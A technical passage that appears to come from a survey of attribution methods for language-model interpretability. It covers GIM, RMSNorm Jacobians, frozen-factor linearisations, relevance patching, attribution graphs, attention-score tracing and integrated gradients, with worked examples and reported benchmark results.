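They developed the temperature step by trial and error, and their own tests suggest that it matters least. They used GIM to rank input tokens and measured the relative drop in the output as they replaced the highest-ranked ones with whitespace. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, leaving out the halving reduced this score by 0.30, leaving out the constant normalisation scale reduced it by 0.12, and leaving out the temperature step reduced it by only 0.01. The temperature step made a somewhat larger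 difference of 0.03 when they replaced the lowest-ranked tokens instead. The three changes work much better together than separately. Self-repair is real, but most of GIM's advantage in ranking tokens comes from the other two changes.

### Better circuits, worse estimates for heads

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark evaluates circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them. For each circuit it measures the share of the full model's logit difference that remains when the excluded edges carry activations from the other prompt. The performance ratio is the average of this share over circuit sizes, and higher is better. The model distance is the average gap between the share and 1, and lower is better. Edin and colleagues used GIM's gradients in edge attribution patching and reported these averages over 11 combinations of task and model:

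| Method | Performance ratio | Model distance |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM has the highest performance ratio by a wide margin. On the indirect object task in Gemma-2-2B, its ratio is 3.54. A ratio above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which happens when they leave out edges that work against that answer. The high ratio is therefore good evidence that GIM distinguishes helpful edges from harmful ones, but weaker evidence that its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Model distance measures this more directly, and on it GIM only ties with integrated gradients and barely improves on the plain method. Edin and colleagues consider model distance flawed because it selects edges by absolute score and so penalises a method for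 correctly identifying harmful ones.

The benchmark also doesn't measure how accurately a method estimates single effects. On the indirect object task in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, patching each edge exactly gives a performance ratio of 1.21, while GIM reaches 2.02. Building a circuit means removing many edges at once, so scores that account for joint effects can select better circuits than scores that give the exact effect of each edge alone.

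GIM usually makes estimates of individual heads' effects worse. Zhang and Wang found a higher top-5 error than with plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests. The error rose from 18% to 55% on the indirect object task in GPT-2, and from 52% to 78% on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. The exception was the "greater than" task in GPT-2, where the error fell from 44% to 41%. GIM was also generally worse at identifying which heads had the largest effects. For factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between the estimated and true top five fell from 46% to 24%.

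Zhang and Wang point out that GIM is meant to find faithful edge-level circuits, so these results don't invalidate it for that use, but they do rule out treating its scores as better estimates of Δ. The test may be incomplete, because Zhang and Wang mention only the softmax change when describing GIM, and that change alone gave small and inconsistent gains in Edin and colleagues' token rankings.

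Another comparison by Zhang and Wang found the opposite. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, the error for attention heads fell from 4.4% with plain attribution patching to 2.9% with AtP* and 2.6% with GIM. These errors cover all heads, not just the five with the largest effects.

The AtP* figure is also hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version, in which GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose activations change region, instead of dropping one layer at a time. The original softmax correction applies only to patched queries and keys, so it would not change the estimate for a head's output.

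## Normalisation layers and frozen nonlinearities

Treating the normalisation scale as a constant in the backward pass was one of the changes that made GIM better at ranking tokens. The derivative of a normalisation step shows why this matters.

### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

RMSNorm divides a vector x with d entries by its root mean square, which is ‖x‖/√d. Without the learned weights that follow and the small constant ε that prevents division by zero, the output is

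n(x) = √d · x/‖x‖

Since x appears both above and below the line, the product rule gives two terms. Moving only the numerator contributes √d·I/‖x‖, where I is the identity matrix. The gradient of ‖x‖ is x̂, the vector of length 1 that points along x, so the denominator contributes −√d·x̂x̂ᵀ/‖x‖. The Jacobian is therefore

J = (√d/‖x‖)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

The matrix x̂x̂ᵀ picks out the part of a change that is parallel to x, so subtracting it from I leaves the perpendicular part. At x = (3, 4), for example, J maps the parallel change (0.3, 0.4) to zero and divides the perpendicular change (−0.4, 0.3) by the scale. LayerNorm behaves the same way after subtracting the mean.

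The Jacobian J of n correctly maps a change parallel to x to zero, because making x longer doesn't affect n(x). This is awkward for attribution because gradient times input then always sums to zero, whatever the value of M. If g is the gradient of M with respect to n(x), the sum is gᵀJx = 0, although the attributions of individual entries can be large. This follows from Euler's theorem with p = 0, since n(kx) = n(x).

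With ε included, some of the total attribution remains. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that passing gradient times input back through LayerNorm multiplies the total by 1 − Var/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the input entries. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 remains.

### Why whole residual streams get bad estimates

The Jacobian shows why the last normalisation spoiled Nanda's estimates for residual streams near the final layer. Suppose M is a linear function of the normalised stream with no constant term, and a patch replaces the whole stream a with c = a + δ. Because Ja = 0, the estimate depends only on Jc:

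Δ̂ = (‖c‖/‖a‖)(M_c − M_a cos θ)

Here M_a and M_c are the values of M before and after the patch, and θ is the angle between a and c. The true effect is M_c − M_a.

If M goes from −3 to 3 and the two streams have the same length, the true effect is 6. The estimate is 5.7 when cos θ is 0.9, 4.5 when it is 0.5, and 3 when the streams are perpendicular, because the estimate then includes the effect of adding the new content but not of removing the old. A difference in length adds a second error. If c is twice as long as a and cos θ is 0.5, the estimate is 9, but the true effect is still 6 because it does not depend on the length of c.

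Patching a single head mostly avoids both errors. Nanda points out that two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and a head's output is usually short compared with the stream. Adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the stream increases the stream's length by only 0.5%.

Nanda suggests treating the normalisation scale as a constant. The Jacobian then becomes (√d/‖a‖)I, and the estimate for the whole stream is

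Δ̂ = (‖c‖/‖a‖)M_c − M_a

This is exact for any angle if the two streams have the same length. If c is twice as long, the estimate is again 9 instead of 6. Nanda considers the constant scale principled if the model doesn't use normalisation to compute anything, and badly wrong if it does. He left open which of these is true of real models.

### Two linear maps for one function

Several other steps in a transformer can be written as a data-dependent factor times a linear function of the input. Freezing the factor at its value from the current run gives a linear map that isn't the tangent.

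| Step | Formula | Factor held constant |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x / scale(x) | scale(x) |
| Attention | Σ A_ij v_j | weights A_ij |
| SiLU | x·σ(x) | σ(x) |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | Φ(x) |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(Wx) ⊙ Zx | SiLU(Wx) |

SiLU, also known as Swish, is a common activation function in newer models. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

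Take SiLU at x = 2, where σ(2) = 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The frozen slope is simply 0.881. The true derivative also includes the movement of σ, so it is σ(2) + 2σ(2)(1 − σ(2)) = 1.091. The two lines give different values away from x = 2:

| x | SiLU | Frozen line | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.64 | 2.85 |

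The frozen line runs from the origin through the curve at x = 2, so it gives f(0) and f(2) exactly. The tangent matches the curve's slope at x = 2 and approximates f(3) much better. For a single activation function, the frozen slope is f(x)/x, which ε-LRP also uses.

The frozen map is therefore suitable for dividing an existing output into contributions. It also gives the effect of a change in a hypothetical model whose gates and scales stay fixed. The tangent is suitable for predicting the effect of a small change in the real model, including the response of the gates and scales, but its contributions generally don't add up to the output. Both can be inaccurate for large changes in the real model. When x falls from 2 to −1, SiLU falls by 2.03, while the frozen line falls by 2.64 and the tangent by 3.27.

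Freezing doesn't solve saturation either. When the input to a GELU neuron goes from −1 to 1, its output rises by 1. The frozen slope predicts a rise of 0.32, which is better than the tangent's −0.17 but still far too small. From −3 to 3, the frozen prediction is 0.008 and the true rise is 3. When attention weights are frozen, the estimated effect of a query or key is always zero, because queries and keys affect the output only through those weights.

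The attributions also depend on which factor is frozen. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 5), freezing x₁ attributes the whole output of 10 to x₂, and freezing x₂ attributes all of it to x₁. Halving both gradients attributes 5 to each input. All three sets of attributions sum to 10, so the total can't be used to choose between them.

### Equivalent linear mappings

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied this kind of freezing to entire language models. The method runs the model on a prompt, freezes every normalisation scale, attention weight and activation gate, and then computes the Jacobian of the final output vector with respect to the input embeddings. Golden calls the result the detached Jacobian, J⁺. It contains one square matrix for each input token, and the output is

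y = Σᵢ J⁺ᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i. In Llama 3.2 3B each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. The method needs a model whose linear layers have no biases, because a bias would leave a constant that no matrix acting on the embeddings could produce.

Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. In double precision, the sum differed from the model's output by less than one part in 10¹³. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings gave a result far from the output. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision, so the remaining error is rounding error.

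Each frozen step reproduces its own output exactly, so algebra guarantees that the whole chain does too. Exact reconstruction is also a weak constraint on a matrix, since for any function that maps a vector x to y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² reproduces y from x. Golden's matrices are more informative than this one because they come from the model's own weights, not because their error is tiny.

#### Low rank

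Golden examined the matrices with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of pieces. Each piece takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by a strength s (the singular value) and outputs the result along a direction u. The stable rank, Σsᵢ²/s²_max, is close to 1 when the strongest piece dominates. Singular values of 10, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.05, even though all three pieces are present.

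Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The matrices for later tokens had higher stable ranks. Golden also matched the directions to their closest tokens. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions matched words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some words with no clear relation to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, the directions became intelligible around layer 25, starting with bridges and roads, and the predicted word "only" became prominent in later layers.

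Golden's evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. Each matrix belongs to one token in one prompt, and another prompt has different matrices with different dominant directions, so the model as a whole may use many dimensions. It's also partly expected that the output directions resemble the prediction. If one piece dominates, token i contributes roughly s(v·xᵢ)u to the output, so u is the direction of whatever that token contributes. Depth may account for some of the low rank, since a product of many matrices is often dominated by one direction. Consistent with this, Golden found that the stable rank of the map from the input to a given layer fell in deeper layers.

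#### Interventions

Suppose a researcher replaces "bridge" with "road" in a prompt. The detached Jacobian from the original prompt keeps the old attention weights, gates and scales when it is applied to the new embedding. The real model recomputes all of these, for the later tokens as well as the replaced one. Golden says that the matrices are extremely different even a short distance away from the original embeddings, but considers this less of a problem because real inputs are always one of a fixed set of tokens. That is reasonable for explaining a given prompt, but it doesn't help with patching, where a researcher wants to know what happens at another point.

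Golden also tried using the matrices to steer models. The method takes the matrix at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplies it by the embeddings of a new prompt and mixes the result into the new prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". The continuations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also mentioned the bridge but made less sense. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture real semantic representations. But a matrix with one dominant component maps most inputs to nearly the same direction, so the method may do little more than add a fixed "Golden Gate Bridge" vector. The published results are a pilot with one example per model.

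### Relevance patching

Researchers working on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had already frozen these factors for a different reason. LRP is supposed to conserve relevance, so the relevance scores in each layer should add up to the output. Normalisation breaks this rule, and so does attention, whose weights and values depend on the same input. *XAI for Transformers* restores conservation by treating attention weights and normalisation scales as constants.

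Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, developed a version of LRP that takes the attention weights into account. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes how the method divides relevance between the weights and the values and uses a separate rule to pass relevance back through the softmax. AttnLRP computes attributions for both inputs and internal activations in about the time of a single backward pass. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), it can be implemented as gradient times input, with modified derivatives for the product, normalisation and activation layers.

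How attention is treated may not matter much for rankings. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared AttnLRP with freezing the attention weights in STATE, a model trained on data from individual cells. The two methods' rankings had correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two kinds of relevance.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought these rules into attribution patching. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP:

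Δ̂ = ρ·δ

It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The rules for computing ρ are:

- **Normalisation:** hold the scale constant.
- **Activation functions:** hold the gate constant, so that GELU has slope Φ(x) and SiLU has slope σ(x).
- **Linear layers:** use the ordinary derivative. Two optional variants reduce noise or emphasise positive contributions.
- **Products in gated MLPs:** halve the gradient, as GIM does.
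- **Attention:** hold the weights constant.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule but didn't use it in their experiments. They kept the ordinary gradient through attention, so queries and keys could still receive credit. The halving applied only to the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, because the others have no gated MLPs.

They compared RelP with attribution patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in which the two names trade places. The table gives the correlation with the true effects from activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

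| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
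| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The improvement was greatest for the residual stream and the MLPs, including the first MLP of GPT-2 Small, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable.

The gains for the residual stream match what the formulas for the final normalisation predict. Two prompts that differ only in the order of two names probably have residual streams of similar length, in which case treating the scale as constant is nearly exact. Results could be worse for prompts that differ more. The experiment also changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

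Correlation would be 1 even if every estimate were half the true effect, so these results don't show that RelP's estimates are the right size. The correlations were weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it isn't clear that RelP scales to larger models.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the sparse autoencoders that Marks and colleagues had trained for Pythia-70M. They used RelP and integrated gradients to select circuits for subject–verb agreement, and measured how much of the model's performance each circuit preserved. The two methods gave similar results, although integrated gradients needed ten steps along its path. RelP did somewhat better for circuits made of neurons and for circuits without the error terms of the attention and MLP layers.

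### Attribution graphs

Freezing the attention weights and normalisation scales still leaves the MLPs nonlinear, and their neurons are hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features trained to reproduce the MLP outputs of a language model. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature is active only if its input (its pre-activation) exceeds a threshold.

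Transcoders trained for an 18-layer research model had up to 10 million features, and those trained for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced that model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. This test was harder than ordinary text because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

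To explain a particular prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues construct a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model and store its attention weights and normalisation scales.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, keeping the stored weights and scales fixed.
3. At each layer and position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output as a constant.

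The result has exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt, and its only nonlinearities are the features' thresholds. The direct effect of feature s on a later feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s → t) is the derivative of t's pre-activation with respect to a_s through the frozen network. The derivative excludes routes through other features, so it includes only the residual stream and the value and output matrices of the attention heads. The incoming effects add up to t's pre-activation. One backward pass from t gives all of them.

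These effects are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and output logits. A full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for 9 should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91, so the account is only approximately right.

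#### Tests against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more broadly by switching off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. One feature's influence on another, summed over all paths in the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing a feature better than direct edges or the feature's activation did.

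These results don't measure the error from ignoring changes in attention, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention weights in the original model as well. They note that direct edges are "nearly forced" to be confirmed under these conditions, because the experiment repeats the same linear calculation. The experiments are informative when they test indirect effects, where one feature changes a second, which then changes a third. For individual case studies, they often chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect and had to push features well below zero to change the output.

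A more demanding test applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting activation changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, the same figures as for two vectors of equal length 37 degrees apart. The errors grew substantially over later layers, and the sizes of the changes became much less accurate than their directions.

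Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation is responsible. If a change adds a perpendicular vector as long as the stream, the stream becomes 41% longer, and the real normalisation shrinks everything in it by 29%. The frozen scale leaves out this reduction at every layer. Freezing the scale makes the contributions add up exactly, but it can also make the predicted effects of large interventions much too big.

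### Explaining the attention pattern

Attribution graphs computed with frozen attention also don't explain why the model attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally". In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as essentially useless in many such cases.

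Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by explaining the attention scores. Before the softmax, a head's score is the product x_qᵀWx_k, where x_q and x_k are the (normalised) residual streams at the query and key positions and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If each stream is a sum of features, multiplying out gives one term for every pair:

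score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀWuⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of feature i at the query and feature j at the key, and uᵢ and uⱼ are their directions. Biases and reconstruction errors add further terms. The expansion of the product is exact, so it needs no derivative with respect to the query or key, although the normalisation before it still has to be linearised. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs to examine.

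To connect these scores to the graph, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. Features several layers apart can influence each other through a huge number of sequences of heads, so the team trains sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and draws edges only between neighbouring layers. Each path then passes through at most one head, but the team has to go back to ordinary gradients through the MLPs because the transcoder no longer replaces them.

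In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the key side of 3–10% of the heads, and the model switched to generic aunt names. When they also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, scaling down fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suggest that other heads normally start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop. Experiments with frozen attention would miss this compensation.

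In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to options with a "correct answer" feature. Weakening that feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one changed the model's answer. In another experiment, the question was whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched the fruit, and another group when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

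Other researchers look for directions inside the heads instead of starting from a fixed set of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, and a head attends strongly when a query and a key align within one of them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) identifies the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a particular pair of tokens.

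Explaining an attention score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, including negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to find which scores were decisive for the attention weight.

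## Integrated gradients: averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients averages the slope at many points between a and a + δ, whereas the tangent and the frozen map both come from a single run. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced the method for network inputs, and researchers later applied it to internal components.

### Derivation and completeness

Let g(t) = M(a + tδ) be the output measure a fraction t of the way along the straight line. By the chain rule, its slope is g′(t) = ∇M(a + tδ)·δ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of the slope is the total change:

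Δ = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt

The dot product is a sum over the entries of the vector, so the integral splits into one term per entry:

IGᵢ = δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂aᵢ(a + tδ) dt

Each term is the change in entry i times the average partial derivative with respect to that entry along the path. The terms add up to Δ exactly, a property called completeness. This still holds with ReLUs if the path crosses their kinks only at isolated points. When we use the method to explain an input, a is a baseline, such as a black image, and a + δ is the actual input.

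For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct attribution of 1. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (2, 5), the partial derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ average 2.5 and 1, so each input gets an attribution of 5, whereas gradient times input gave each 10.

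Completeness concerns the change in output when all entries change together, so a single attribution need not equal the effect of changing that entry alone. For example, when the inputs to 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gets an attribution of ½, although setting either one back to 0 leaves the output at 1.

### The axioms and the uniqueness claim

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies the method by listing properties that an attribution should have:

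- **Sensitivity:** if the input and baseline differ in one entry and give different outputs, that entry gets a nonzero attribution.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- **Dummy:** an entry that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
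- **Completeness:** the attributions sum to the change in output.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two entries never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Gradient times input fails the sensitivity axiom on 1 − ReLU(1 − x). DeepLIFT satisfies that axiom but fails implementation invariance. The paper's example uses the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which have the same output everywhere. At (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network, and 2 and −1 for the second. They differ because DeepLIFT's slopes depend on whether the 1 is subtracted after the first ReLU, as in the first network, or before it, as in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

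Path methods can also use paths other than the straight line, and the choice can change the attributions. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the straight line gives ½ to each input. Moving x₁ first and then x₂ gives 0 to x₁, because the product stays at 0 while x₁ moves, and 1 to x₂. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" cites a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman, about dividing the cost of a joint project, to support the claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. It then proves that, among methods that use a single path, only the straight-line method also satisfies symmetry.

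Both claims need conditions. Averaging the attributions from several paths preserves all these axioms, as the paper notes. The Shapley–Shubik method averages attributions over every order of changing the inputs one at a time. For min(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 3), it gives ½ to each input, while integrated gradients gives everything to x₁. The paper calls the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Its stronger argument is practical, since even one ordering requires a model run for each input.

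The theorem from economics also doesn't carry over directly. In the product example, doubling the attributions from moving x₁ first and subtracting those from moving x₂ first gives −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. This rule satisfies the four axioms for any function, but it is neither a path method nor an average of path methods. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) identified the mismatch between the functions in the two fields. They restored the claim by adding an axiom that forbids negative attributions when the function never falls on the way from baseline to input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offers several alternative sets of axioms, and the method's uniqueness depends on which axioms one accepts.

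### The baseline and what completeness leaves open

For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the attribution is 1 with a baseline of 0 and 0 with a baseline of 1. Both are correct because they measure changes from different baselines. Because of the factor δᵢ, a black pixel gets zero attribution against a black baseline, as it does with gradient times input, even if the network recognises an object by its dark parts.

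*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. The no-signal condition excludes adversarial images, which can have a near-zero score for a class but would leave traces of their construction in the attributions. For text, the paper uses the all-zero embedding and argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. This is a reason to expect a neutral baseline, but it doesn't show that the network behaves normally on that input. Patching experiments use a second prompt as the baseline, which at least makes the comparison explicit.

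Even with a good baseline, the attributions may not show what happens near the input. For example, M(x) = x goes from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. So does a function that rises from 0 with slope 3 until x = ½ and then falls with slope −1. Any complete method therefore gives x an attribution of 1 in both cases, but increasing x slightly beyond 1 raises the first function and lowers the second.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. For moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks, a method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves around an input. The result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and applies to uses such as finding spurious features. It concerns what can happen somewhere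 in a rich class, so it doesn't imply that the attributions are uninformative for a typical trained network. Complete attributions also still sum to the change in the model's output from baseline to input, which is the change that patching studies. To study small changes, a researcher can use the plain gradient, which is not complete, or run the model on changed inputs.

### The sum as numerical integration

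A computer replaces the integral with an average over m points, and the choice of points matters. Take again the attention weight whose relative score goes from −6 to +2. The true rise is 0.878, and the estimates are:

| Where the gradients are taken | 1 gradient | 5 gradients | 10 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of each interval | 0.020 | 0.779 | 0.833 |
| End of each interval | 0.840 | 0.943 | 0.915 |
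| Middle of each interval | 0.840 | 0.887 | 0.881 |

Using only the gradient at the start is ordinary attribution patching. Going from five gradients to ten roughly halves the error of the first two rules and divides the error of the midpoint rule by four. The midpoint rule does better because errors on the two sides of each midpoint largely cancel.

A single gradient at the midpoint of the path gives the exact change in M if M is quadratic along the path. Let M along the path be g(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t², with t running from 0 to 1. The true change is c₁ + c₂. The slope is c₁ + 2c₂t, which equals c₁ + c₂ at t = ½. At t = 0 the slope is c₁, which omits c₂, the quadratic term that causes the leading error of attribution patching. The midpoint gradient therefore includes the effect of the Hessian without computing second derivatives. When one patch changed both inputs of an AND, M was u² and the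 gradient at u = 0 gave an estimate of 0. The gradient at u = ½ gives the correct value, 1.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* takes gradients at the end of each interval and finds that 20 to 300 of them usually bring the sum within 5% of the true change. For a translation model, it uses 100 to 1,000. It recommends comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output and increasing m if they disagree. This check takes almost no compute, but errors in different entries can cancel in the sum.

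### A test of midpoint gradients

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared gradients at the base point and the midpoint in a setting where the true effect is known. They patched the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. The prediction depends on nothing else, so the patched model gives exactly the output of the other run. M was the logit difference between the two runs' correct answers, so in most models the final normalisation is the only nonlinear step between the patch and M.

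Their main test sets contained every pair of prompts in both directions. Averaging the base-point estimate over both directions gives the trapezoid rule, ½(g′(0) + g′(1)), which uses the slopes at the two ends of the path. Its error (estimate minus true effect) is about g‴/12, where g‴ is the third derivative along the path. The midpoint estimate has an error of about −g‴/24, so moving the gradient to the midpoint should halve the error and reverse its sign.

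Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this in 915 combinations of task and model, using 13 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Both errors were nonzero in 882 combinations and had opposite signs in 880 of these. The median ratio of midpoint error to base-point error was −0.52, and the middle half of the ratios lay between −0.53 and −0.51. Each model's median midpoint error was between 0.05% and 3.8% of the true effect. They left out Gemma-2-9B, which caps its logits with another nonlinear function, after seeing that the approximation was less accurate for that model.

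Given the predicted relation, adding one third of the trapezoid estimate to two thirds of the midpoint estimate cancels their leading errors. This weighted average is Simpson's rule. In the sigmoid example with five intervals, the trapezoid rule gives 0.861 and the midpoint rule gives 0.887. Their weighted average is 0.878, with an error of about 0.00002.

The test confirms the theory only where the network is almost linear, so it provides little evidence about patches in earlier layers. The factor of two also depends on including both directions, because their quadratic errors cancel in the average. For a patch in one direction, the base-point estimate keeps its quadratic error, so the midpoint estimate should have a larger advantage. But in the test sets without reversed pairs, the base-point estimate was significantly closer to the truth on one task in each Llama model.

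### Integrating inside the network

To measure the effect of patching one attention head with integrated gradients, a researcher would set the head's output to m points between a and a + δ and run the model forwards and backwards at each. By completeness, the attributions of the head's entries add up to Δ, but a single patched forward run gives Δ exactly. Zhang and Wang, who compare this approach with Hessian-based corrections, estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters. Integrating a separate path for each component makes sense mainly for dividing an effect among parts, such as the sparse autoencoder latents that Marks and colleagues scored.

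Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a cheaper method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It moves the whole input instead of each component:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and store the change δᵤ in every component's output.
2. Blend the two prompts' token embeddings in m different proportions.
3. Run the model on each blend and backpropagate to the input of every component v.
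4. Average the gradients over the m runs and multiply by δᵤ.

The score of the edge from u to v is

Δ̂(u → v) = δᵤ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(blend k)

Each backward pass gives gradients for all edges, so compute grows with m, not with the number of components. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. Their blends include the clean prompt but not the fully corrupted one, so m = 1 is the same as ordinary edge attribution patching. Implementations vary, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that the two methods differ at m = 1 in the benchmark code it uses.

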